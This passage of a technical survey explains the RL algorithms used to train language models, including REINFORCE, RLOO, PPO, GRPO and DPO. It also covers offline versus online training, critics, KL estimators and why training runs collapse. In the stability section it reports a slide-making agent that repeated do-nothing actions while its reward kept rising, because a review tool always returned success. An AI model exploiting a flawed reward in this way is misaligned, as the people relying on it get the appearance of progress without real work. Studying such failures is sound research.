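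Fresh human labels on the policy's own answers can correct that kind of mistake. Razin and colleagues tested the idea with simulated labels, replacing pairs written by other models with pairs from the starting policy. Replacing all of them raised accuracy on the policy's answers from 58.7% to 66.0% and doubled the reward variance, but accuracy on other models' answers fell from 76.2% to 63.0%. Replacing three quarters gave 65.6% on the policy's answers and 73.2% on other models' answers, which looks like a better compromise. A standard benchmark could score the refreshed reward model lower even though it suits the policy better. A team that can afford only one remedy should probably buy these labels, and collect more once the policy has changed noticeably.

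## Choosing the algorithm that updates the policy

Once a team has a reward, it has to choose how the scored answers will change the policy's weights. PPO was the standard algorithm in early RLHF. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) became popular because it is simple and needs little compute. Much of the training on verifiable rewards moved to GRPO after DeepSeek used it for its R1 reasoning model in 2025. Recent comparisons suggest that the choice of algorithm often matters less than whether the policy trains on answers it has just generated.

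### The policy gradient

The goal is to raise the average reward of the answers the policy writes. The gradient of that average is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

To estimate the gradient of the expected reward, the algorithm samples an answer, finds the change in weights that would make the answer more likely, and multiplies that change by the reward. Ronald Williams published this method, REINFORCE, in 1992.

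Raw rewards make the estimate noisy. If two equally likely answers have rewards of 10 and 11, sampling either one makes it more likely, so an unlucky run of samples can favour the worse answer. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 turns the rewards into advantages of −0.5 and 0.5, and then a single sample of either answer moves the policy in the right direction. The baseline does not bias the gradient as long as it doesn't depend on the sampled answer, because

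$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

### RLOO, PPO and GRPO

REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline (RLOO) samples $G$ answers to each prompt and compares each reward with the average of the others:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

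Here $R_i$ is the answer's reward minus its KL penalty. The method needs no second network, and the gradient stays unbiased because the baseline leaves out the answer's own reward.

PPO gets its baseline from a critic, a second network $V$ that reads the prompt and the tokens written so far and predicts the final reward. It also allows several updates on one batch of answers. For each answer, it maximises

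$$\sum_t\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the answer and $\hat A_t$ is the advantage of token $t$. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops affecting the update once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. In the first update on a fresh batch every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect.

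The advantage comes from generalised advantage estimation (GAE). Without discounting, it is

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{\ell\ge0}\lambda^{\ell}\big[r_{t+\ell}+V(s_{t+\ell+1})-V(s_{t+\ell})\big],$$

where $s_t$ is the text before token $t$ and $r_t$ is the reward for that token, usually zero until the last one. Suppose the critic predicts 0.25 at the start of an answer and 0.80 after one important token, and the answer earns a reward of 1. At $\lambda=1$, every token up to and including the important one has an advantage of $1-0.25=0.75$, and later tokens have 0.20. At $\lambda=0$, the important token has 0.55, the last token has 0.20 and all the others have zero. Lower values of $\lambda$ therefore rely more on the critic's intermediate predictions, a practice called bootstrapping. They usually reduce noise but add bias if the critic is wrong.

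GRPO removes the critic and keeps the clipping. It maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big),\qquad A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)},$$

where $|y_i|$ is the answer's length in tokens. Every token in an answer has the same advantage. If the team uses a KL penalty, it is usually a separate term in the loss, whereas RLOO subtracts it from the reward. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats this and the clipping as the main practical differences between the two methods.

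### One group of four answers

Suppose a policy writes four answers to a maths problem and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0.

| Baseline | Correct answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the other answers (RLOO) | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| Group average | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Group average, divided by standard deviation (GRPO) | 1.73 | −0.58 |

The standard deviation here is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.43$. In each row, the correct answer's advantage is three times as large as a wrong answer's, with the opposite sign. For this prompt, changing the learning rate could therefore make any of these methods produce the same update as another. The methods differ when a batch contains several prompts, because GRPO rescales each group separately.

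If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, so DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, discards such groups and samples other prompts. Scores from a reward model hardly ever tie exactly, but GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which can magnify tiny differences. For scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50, GRPO gives the same advantages as for one correct answer and three wrong ones, while RLOO gives only 0.01 for the first response and about −0.003 for each of the others.

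### GRPO's length and difficulty biases

Dividing by an answer's length weakens the per-token penalty on long wrong answers. In the example, a wrong answer of 100 tokens has an advantage of −0.0058 per token, and one of 1,000 tokens has −0.00058. Among correct answers, short ones get more reinforcement per token. The policy therefore learns to produce shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones.

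Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, removed the divisions by length and standard deviation from GRPO and called the result Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths problems with a program checking the answers. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even as the reward gains slowed. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter, with similar accuracy. Some growth in answer length may therefore come from the loss, although researchers have often taken it as a sign that a model is learning to reason.

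Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although it isn't part of PPO's objective. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a method based on fine-tuning also produced longer answers when it trained on wrong answers as well as correct ones. *What Broke & Why* recommends Dr. GRPO when answers get longer during a run but accuracy stays flat.

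The difficulty bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose the policy solves one problem in one of eight attempts and another in four of eight. If the algorithm only subtracts the group average, the absolute advantages add up to 1.75 for the harder problem and 4 for the other, so the harder one has 44% as much weight. After GRPO's division, the totals are 5.3 and 8, so the harder one has 66% as much weight. Very easy problems gain weight in the same way.

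It is less clear that this extra weight does any harm. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulated training on 6,000 prompts, with a program giving rewards of 0 or 1, and GRPO raised average success on the hardest quarter to 99% in 150 steps. But each simulated prompt had its own one-parameter policy, so progress on one prompt couldn't interfere with progress on another, whereas in a language model it can. The extra weight would also do harm if some problems only seemed hard because their answer keys were wrong.

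### Deriving DPO

DPO starts from the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, in which the optimal policy $\pi_\star$ gives each answer its reference probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, divided by $Z(x)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$, which nobody could compute, cancels. Replacing $\pi_\star$ with the policy in training turns the reward model's loss into a loss for the policy:

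$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]\big),\qquad \Delta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

Here $\Delta(y)$ measures how much more likely an answer has become than it was under the reference model. Training starts with $\Delta$ at zero for both answers, so the predicted preference is 50%. At $\beta=0.1$, predicting that 73% of people prefer the chosen answer requires the ratio between the two answers' probabilities to grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. In a 200-token answer, an average change of only about 5% per token is enough to produce that factor.

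DPO needs no reward model or critic, and the policy generates no answers during training. The loss therefore doesn't directly control the probability of answers outside the dataset. Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C equal probability, and the data compare only A and B. The loss depends only on the ratio between the policy's probabilities for A and B, so it is the same whether the policy gives C 1% or 90%. It can even fall while both A and B become less likely. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model scores C, and the KL penalty also applies to it.

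*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* states that DPO has all of RLHF's solutions and others. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) also finds that the two match only under certain conditions, and proposes a corrected loss. This loss beat DPO by 0.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 (25.2% against 24.6%) and by 3.7 points on Arena-Hard.

### Comparisons of DPO and PPO

The main dispute in 2024 was over whether to use DPO or PPO. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model with each method on five preference datasets. PPO used a reward model trained on the same pairs that DPO used directly. Averaged over the datasets, PPO scored 0.7 points higher. It was 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. The choice of data mattered far more, since DPO's average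 score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) compared more algorithms on summaries and dialogue. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's answers to reference answers. Every method except DPO used a learned reward.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
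| RLOO, two answers per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE, average of past rewards as baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Per-token policy gradient, critic as baseline only | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

RLOO did best throughout, but the PPO results may be unreliable. On the dialogue task, PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 61 for RLOO and 104 for DPO, which suggests that the PPO run had gone wrong. Ivison and colleagues did not have this problem, so PPO's poor results here may be due more to the difficulty of tuning it than to a limit on how well it can work.

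By 2026, most attempts to improve DPO's loss seemed to matter much less than the choice of data. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K with 20 versions of DPO, using five random seeds for each. None was significantly better than the original. The largest gain, 4.1 points, was significant before correcting for multiple comparisons but not after, so a moderate improvement remains possible. In separate runs with the same model, a version of GRPO reached 58.0%, SFT 54.4% and DPO 49.1%.

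Even these differences may have little to do with reasoning. On the harder MATH benchmark, the five methods tested scored within 0.54 points of each other. Li suggests that GSM8K mostly rewards correct answer formatting. The 3-billion-parameter base model scored 62.9% with a lenient answer parser and 10.7% with a strict one. The ranking also changed with model size. SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model, was the worst of the main preference methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion, where it scored 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%. Li did not run online RL at that size.

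*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared six algorithms on Llama-3.2-3B and found similarly small differences among five of them, including DPO, PPO and GRPO. Their average scores across eight kinds of task ranged from 6.23 to 6.62, close to the starting model's 6.33. The sixth, ORPO, fell to 2.12.

### Offline and online training

PPO differs from DPO both in its loss and in training on answers generated during training. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, separated these differences by running DPO online. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, reward scores determine a better and a worse one, and the policy trains on that pair with the usual DPO loss. They varied how often the copy of the model that writes the answers received the latest weights.

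They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately on maths, where a program checked the answers, and on real chatbot requests, where a learned reward model scored the responses. The maths column shows accuracy, and the other two show scores from a GPT-4 judge.

| Training | New weights for the answer writer | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 27.3% | 21.3% |
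| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.3% |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% | 59.4% |
| Online DPO | Every update | 58.7% | 83.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO | Every update | 58.1% | 75.2% | 55.0% |

Fresh answers improved DPO with both kinds of reward, and the improvement was much larger on open-ended requests. With fresh answers, DPO did about as well as GRPO. Which of the two did better on chat depends on the judge and the benchmark. With a second judge, GRPO led on Arena-Hard by 54.3% to 50.4%. Online DPO scored 62.8% on AlpacaEval with this judge, so the size of the gains is less certain than their direction.

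*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) also compared online and offline training, again using DPO for both, and found a gap of 10 to 12 points in win rate on summaries. The online version used no new human labels. A reward model trained on the original pairs ranked 25 answers from the policy, and DPO then trained the policy on the best and worst.

Offline training is still useful when rollouts are expensive. *OffSeeker* (2026) trained research agents with DPO on about 21,000 pairs of recorded trajectories scored by a judge model, so the agents did not have to search during training.

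### Why fresh answers help

One explanation is data coverage. According to a theorem by Yuda Song and colleagues, summarised in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), offline methods such as DPO need preference data covering every answer the policy might give. Online RL needs less coverage because the KL penalty on the policy's own answers keeps it near the reference model. The example with answers A, B and C shows this weakness of offline methods.

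Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, add that coverage improves during online training. Each update brings the policy closer to the best one, so the next batch contains more of the answers the best policy would give. In their theory, halving the remaining error takes about four times as many comparisons offline, but only a fixed number of extra comparisons online. However, the theory assumes that every new pair's label reflects the true preferences, while a team that uses a reward model gets only that model's estimates of them.

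Swamy and colleagues also object to the idea that on-policy answers are valuable in themselves. If a reward model learned from the old preference pairs, its labels on new answers add no information about what people want. They prove that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy if the policy and reward model can represent the same rewards and training is perfect. Their experiments still showed a gap between the two methods, so they looked for another cause.

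They propose that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and RL then searches only for policies that do well under that rule. Two experiments support this. When the summaries were only two words long, which should make writing about as easy as judging, online training gained about one point at most. Online training also brought no gain when the reward was word overlap with a human-written summary, a rule the reward model couldn't apply without knowing that summary.

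But these tests don't rule out coverage as an explanation. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers a larger share of them. In another of their experiments, the offline pairs came from the starting policy, and the first round of online training no longer beat offline DPO, but online training from the DPO model still helped. Both results suggest that answers from the current policy matter.

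The ease of judging can't be the whole explanation for Lanchantin's results either, because the same reward model or program labelled the answers in both the offline and online runs. Coverage and freshness are more likely causes there. A simpler judging rule may explain how Swamy's reward model could improve a policy without new human labels. Online training still leaves a policy exposed to mistakes in the reward. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) shows that as the samples cover more of the policy's answers, online DPO's objective approaches that of RLHF and takes on the reward model's bias.

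### Whether to train a critic

The main evidence from experiments with learned rewards is against relying heavily on a critic. When Ahmadian and colleagues lowered PPO's $\lambda$ from 1 towards 0, which makes it rely more on the critic, the reward fell steadily. A plain average of past rewards was also at least as good a baseline as a critic, with a win rate on summaries of 70.7% compared with 70.4%. They argue that gradients are less noisy than in traditional RL because a fine-tuned model concentrates its probability on a few likely tokens. But the answers in their dialogue runs were only about 40 to 60 tokens long for most methods, so the result may not extend to long reasoning or agent tasks.

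With verifiable rewards, the choice between PPO, which trains a critic, and GRPO, which doesn't, depends on the batch size (the number of rollouts per update), according to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. On maths with Qwen2.5-3B, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batch sizes of 4 and 16, while GRPO tied or led at 1,024 and above. On command-line tasks with Qwen3.5-4B, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. Earlier papers reporting that critics help had often tested a single batch size, such as 128 or 512.

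They explain the pattern by asking how closely each method's update points in the direction of the true gradient. The expected cosine of the angle between them is roughly

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}},$$

where $B$ is the batch size, $c$ is the cosine for the method's average gradient, and $\nu$ is the amount of noise in a single rollout's gradient. A critic lowers $\nu$, but its errors also lower $c$, and a larger batch reduces only the noise. With made-up values of $c=0.6$ and $\nu=100$ for PPO, and $c=0.9$ and $\nu=1{,}000$ for GRPO, PPO is ahead at a batch size of 100 (0.42 against 0.27) and GRPO is ahead at 10,000 (0.86 against 0.60). They cross at 620. The formula fitted measurements on two simulated control tasks closely, but Wei and colleagues did not measure gradients in language models.

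Methods with a critic lost mainly when they bootstrapped too much. GRPO overtook the version of PPO that gave the actual final reward almost no weight at early tokens, but it only matched versions that gave it a weight of at least 14% on maths tasks or 51% on command-line tasks. Which algorithm needed less GPU time on the command-line tasks depended on batch size. PPO with a batch size of 128 matched GRPO with 512 in about a quarter of the GPU time, while at 2,048 GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less GPU time.

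A team with few, compute-intensive rollouts therefore has a good reason to try a critic, while one that can generate a thousand or more short answers per update probably doesn't need it. However, the command-line results come from one training seed per setting. The critics also had access to information hidden from the policy, such as the reference solution or the hidden tests, which has no equivalent for open-ended requests. Nobody has yet repeated this comparison across batch sizes with a reward learned from human feedback.

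### Credit per token or per answer

When the only reward comes at the end, an algorithm can treat the whole answer as one action or each token as an action. Both give the same gradient if every token has the same advantage, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The gradients differ only when a critic, a per-token KL penalty or a reward for part of the answer makes the advantage vary between tokens.

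With learned rewards, Ahmadian and colleagues found no benefit from using a per-token policy gradient. REINFORCE on whole answers did slightly better in all three of their comparisons, by 0.3 to 3.0 points. Zeqiu Wu and colleagues' rewards for individual sentences are a different case because annotators had marked where the mistakes were, whereas a critic has to estimate their location from final scores alone.

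With verifiable rewards, researchers can estimate how much each step in an answer changes the chance of success. They stop the answer partway through, let the policy finish it many times, and count the successes. If 8 of 16 continuations succeed when started just before a step and 2 of 16 succeed when started just after it, the step lowered the estimated chance of success by 37.5 percentage points. GRPO would give the tokens in that step the same advantage as every other token in the answer. VinePPO, a method from Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues, trains on such estimates, but checking ten points in an answer with 16 continuations each requires generating 160 partial answers.

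A critic should supply the same information more cheaply. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found that it often doesn't. In maths runs with Qwen3-4B-Base, the measured chance of success changed sharply between steps while the critic's predictions stayed nearly flat. Part of the reason is that the critic's training target is the same final reward $R$ at every token. For predictions $v_1,\dots,v_T$ with average $\bar v$,

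$$\frac1T\sum_t (v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_t (v_t-\bar v)^2.$$

The last term penalises any variation in the critic's predictions within an answer. With enough continuations from every point, predicting the true chances of success would still minimise the average loss. In practice, the critic usually has only one outcome to learn from for each partial answer, and neighbouring tokens produce nearly identical updates.

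Li and colleagues report that training the critic on only three well-separated positions in each answer reduced its squared error by 36%, 11% and 21% at three points along the answer, and produced better policies with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Comparing GRPO with PPO that uses a standard critic may therefore underestimate the value of per-token credit, because the standard critic provides so little of it. The case for finer credit is strongest for long tasks with checkable outcomes and remains weak for short answers with a learned reward.

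### How long to reuse old answers

Generating answers takes much of the time in RL, so teams would like to make many updates with each batch. But once the policy changes, those answers come from an older version of it. PPO's ratio between the new and old policies' probabilities is meant to correct for this, and PPO clips the ratio to limit how far one batch can move the policy.

In Ahmadian and colleagues' runs with learned rewards, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did not hurt performance. This shows only that their policies changed slowly between batches. The semi-online DPO runs are a stronger test. With a learned reward, generating answers with the same weights for 5 or 10 updates reduced performance little or not at all. With verifiable maths rewards, even 100 updates did no harm, with a score of 58.9% on MATH-500 compared with 58.7% for fully online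 DPO.

GRPO seems to be less tolerant of off-policy data, though the evidence comes only from verifiable rewards. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), accuracy fell for all three algorithms used to train Qwen3-8B-Base as the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16. In *Probe the Harness* (2026), a small maths model trained with GRPO's advantages and PPO's clipping ended at 10% to 28% on GSM8K when the copy of the model that generated answers received new weights only every 96 updates. In a longer run with new weights every 64 updates, accuracy peaked at 82.2% and ended at 72.3%.

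The contrast with DPO at 100 updates may come from the losses. DPO's gradient on a pair shrinks once the policy clearly separates the two answers, and its loss doesn't use the probability the older policy gave those answers. But the studies also used different models, batch sizes and learning rates, so the loss may not be the cause.

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) tested up to 1,024 updates per batch with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Old answers were still useful, and looser clipping let the policy learn from them at first, but the run then collapsed. The study traced the damage to updates that lower the probability of answers outside the range where the old and new policies overlap. Filtering those updates better might therefore allow more reuse than limiting how old a batch can be.

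Another option is to mix old and new answers in each batch. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) found that batches split evenly between the two performed as well as entirely new ones, with half as many new samples. Its critic evaluates actions in written language, so the result may not hold for PPO or GRPO. For either of those, a few updates per batch is the safer starting point, and no published evidence supports making many more when training on a learned reward.

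## Keeping a training run stable

RL runs often improve for hundreds of updates and then collapse. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to use the command line, and many of their early runs failed after about 300 updates. The traditional safeguard is the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to a frozen reference model. Several recent recipes drop it and instead limit how far the policy can move from the copy of the model that generated the latest answers. This seems to work with verifiable rewards but is riskier with learned rewards, because the KL penalty also limits over-optimisation there.

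### How runs fail

| Failure | What the curve does | What the answers look like |
|---|---|---|
| KL explosion | Divergence from the reference model climbs steeply and doesn't level off | Nonsense, repeated text, sudden changes of language |
| Entropy collapse | Entropy of the next-token distribution falls towards zero | The same solution or action every time |
| Runaway length | Answers keep growing while the reward stays flat | Redundant steps and circular reasoning |
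| Loss of reward | Reward drops sharply and doesn't recover | Any of the above |

KL can rise without anything being wrong, but Lambert warns in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

Entropy collapse often comes with fast learning. *Ring-Zero* compares four algorithms on a 104-billion-parameter base model learning maths. CISPO, which keeps a gradient for every token and caps only its weight, learned fastest and was the most likely to collapse. DAPO came second on both counts and GRPO third. GSPO kept entropy high, but its answers barely grew longer, so it was poor at getting a base model to start reasoning at length.

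A training run can be unhealthy even when entropy is high. *RAGEN v2* describes agents whose reasoning varies from sample to sample but hardly depends on the prompt. Entropy doesn't detect this because it measures only how much the answers to one prompt vary. Mutual information between prompts and answers, which measures how much an answer reveals about its prompt, tracked final performance much better than entropy did.

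Answers can grow longer because of how the loss adds up tokens. In the first stage of *Ring-Zero*, a long correct answer moved the weights more than a short one, and answers gained redundant steps. Doubling the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens made answers much longer but barely raised the reward. *Ring-Zero* later divided each answer's loss by its length, the same division that Dr. GRPO removes. Dividing by length should curb growth when long answers are mostly right and encourage it when they are mostly wrong.

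Answers can also shrink until the model stops reasoning. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) counts a run as collapsed if reasoning on MATH-500 averages under 500 tokens and accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 updates. Every GRPO run that penalised the length of wrong answers collapsed, even when the penalty was 30 times weaker than the bonus for short correct answers. This is probably because, when all the answers to a problem are wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, and GRPO magnifies that difference by dividing by the standard deviation.

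The reward curve can even improve during a collapse. *Learning to Present* (2026) used GRPO without a KL penalty to train an agent that makes slides. Each successful step earned a bonus of 0.01, and the slide-review tool always returned success. By update 300, the agent took two useful actions and then repeated itself for the remaining 33 turns, while its average reward continued to rise from about −1 towards 0. The paper attributes the collapse to both the bonus and the missing KL penalty, but suggests penalizing tool calls that change nothing as a more direct fix.

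### Estimating the KL penalty

Computing the KL divergence exactly would require a sum over every possible answer, so teams estimate it from answers sampled from the current policy. For each token in an answer, they subtract the reference model's log-probability from the policy's, then add up the differences. This estimate is correct on average, but it can be negative for a single answer, even though the true divergence is never negative.

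John Schulman described this estimator and two alternatives in 2020. If $u$ is the reference model's probability for the sampled token divided by the policy's, the three are

$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12(\log u)^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u.$$

Suppose the policy gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, and the reference model gives them 90% and 10%. The true KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is 0.51 nats.

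| Estimator | If the first token comes up | If the second comes up | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | −0.59 | 1.61 | 0.51 |
| $k_2$ | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.73 |
| $k_3$ | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

Here $k_3$ is less noisy than $k_1$. It is still correct on average because $u$ averages 1 over the policy's own samples. $k_2$ is biased, but only slightly when the two models are close.

The penalty also depends on whether the team subtracts the estimate from the reward or adds it to the loss, so two runs with the same $\beta$ can apply different penalties. Subtracting $k_1$ from the reward works as intended. Adding $k_1$ to the loss has no effect on average because its gradient averages zero, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't bias the policy gradient. For a single token sampled from the current policy, adding $k_2$ to the loss gives the gradient of the reverse KL, as intended, while adding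 $k_3$ gives the gradient of the forward KL.

### From a controller to a fixed coefficient

The first paper to use RLHF on language models, by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues in 2019, set a target for the divergence and adjusted $\beta$ to reach it:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = (1 + 0.1\,e)\,\beta, \qquad e = \frac{D}{D^*} - 1.$$

Here $D$ is the measured divergence, $D^*$ is the target, and the controller clips the relative error $e$ to between −0.2 and 0.2. If the target is 6 and the measured divergence is 9, the relative error is 0.5. The controller clips this to 0.2, so $\beta$ grows by 2%. At that rate, $\beta$ takes about 35 updates to double, which is too slow to stop a sudden explosion. The controller was more useful for comparing experiments, since runs with different random seeds ended up at about the same divergence.

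Most teams later switched to a small fixed $\beta$. Lambert gives 0.05 as the value in open-instruct, an open-source training library, while *Ring-Zero* used 0.0001. These values are hard to compare because their effect depends on the reward scale, the estimator and where the penalty is applied. *Ring-Zero* also replaced its reference model with the latest checkpoint every 400 updates, so its penalty limited how fast the policy drifted rather than its total drift.

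### Recipes without the penalty

According to Lambert, the GLM-5 team removed the KL penalty to speed up improvement, and the recipes for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 use neither this penalty nor a reference model. Leaving out the reference model also saves memory and one scoring pass per answer.

Lambert, one of TMax's authors, reports that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets $\beta$ to zero. Instability did not appear in trajectories with fewer than five assistant turns and grew in those with more than ten. TMax's training tasks took about 25 to 30 steps each, well into the unstable range. With rewards from automated tests, the recipe raised Qwen 3.5 9B from 20.5% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks.

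Several other changes helped keep TMax stable. In an early experiment, groups of 32 answers per prompt limited collapse better than groups of 8, with the total batch size unchanged. With more reliable sandboxes (the isolated environments in which the agent runs its commands), a run that would otherwise collapse at 300 updates could continue smoothly to 1,000. A plausible reason is that random sandbox failures give good work a reward of zero, so training pushes the policy away from good work.

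Researchers disagree about why training on long tool-using trajectories is so fragile. One of several explanations summarised in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) is that successful and failed trajectories share many of the same tool calls, so punishing the failures also makes useful calls less likely. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) reports a run that fits this explanation, in which a 3-billion-parameter model's maths accuracy rose and then fell below that of the version without tools. The model used tools about as often as before, but more of its calls failed, and wrong trajectories contained more calls than correct ones. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), splitting each trajectory into several training samples with a long shared beginning made training collapse quickly. Using only one turn from each trajectory fixed this.

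*Ring-Zero* provides the strongest evidence against dropping the KL penalty. Without it, the 104-billion-parameter model's entropy collapsed and its reward crashed, whereas a run with the penalty stayed stable. Other safeguards may explain the difference from TMax. *Ring-Zero* used a CISPO-style update, which keeps every token's gradient however far the policy has moved, and made up to 16 updates per batch. TMax blocks updates to tokens whose probability has already changed too much. The KL penalty may have compensated for the lack of such a limit in *Ring-Zero*. The team removed the penalty in the second stage, after fine-tuning the base model on shortened solutions had given it a more stable starting point.

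A run can collapse even with a penalty if it trains on answers that are too old. In *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), researchers trained Qwen2-1.5B on grade-school maths with a large delay between generating answers and training on them. A penalty of 0.001 didn't prevent the collapse, and the best accuracy was lower than without the penalty.

### Drift from the sampler

Most teams generate answers with a fast inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with a separate training engine, such as Megatron. The engines hold the same weights but differ in how they round numbers and order calculations, so they give slightly different probabilities to the same token. Strictly speaking, the policy is then trained on answers from a different model.

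Small rounding errors matter because a softmax exponentiates the network's raw scores (logits) to turn them into probabilities. BF16, a common 16-bit format, can represent numbers between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125. If the engines round a rare token's logit to neighbouring steps, its probability differs by a factor of $e^{0.125}$, or about 13%. PPO's usual limit is 20%, so this error alone uses up much of the allowed change. The gap widens further while answers wait for training, because the weights keep changing.

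*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied this drift by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems it could already solve, so a stable algorithm should approach 100% training accuracy. With algorithms that put no limit on the size of the change, the gap between the engines kept growing until performance collapsed, even at very low learning rates.

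Calculating the most sensitive parts of the network in 32-bit precision reduces the gap between the engines at its source. *Ring-Zero* did this for the attention softmax and the output layer and kept the rest in BF16, which eliminated sudden spikes in the loss. TMax did it for the output layer alone. That made the largest differences between the engines much smaller for Qwen 3.5 9B, but Qwen 3 8B had shown no such spikes even without the fix, so it makes sense to measure the gap on a given model first. A 2025 paper by Qi and colleagues proposed training in FP16, which takes up the same space as BF16 and rounds more finely but covers a narrower range of numbers.

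In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their subnetworks, the training and inference engines may also choose different subnetworks for the same token. One remedy, rollout router replay, reuses the inference engine's choices during training.

The ratio in the policy update should also reflect the gap between the training and inference engines. *Ring-Zero* divided the training engine's current probability for each token by the probability the inference engine had used to sample it. This kept training stable, while a standard ratio based only on the inference engine led to collapse within about 800 updates. Qi and colleagues found that the limit on policy changes should also be measured from the inference engine's probabilities. Many open-source programs recompute the old probabilities with the training engine and limit changes relative to those, and switching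 to this method was enough to make a stable run collapse. Skipping the recomputation also saves about 25% of the training cost.

### Where PPO's clipping goes wrong

PPO limits each token's probability ratio, which is a poor measure of how much the policy has changed. Qi and colleagues propose divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), which instead limits how much probability moves. The table compares the two methods for a token whose probability rises in a good answer or falls in a bad one.

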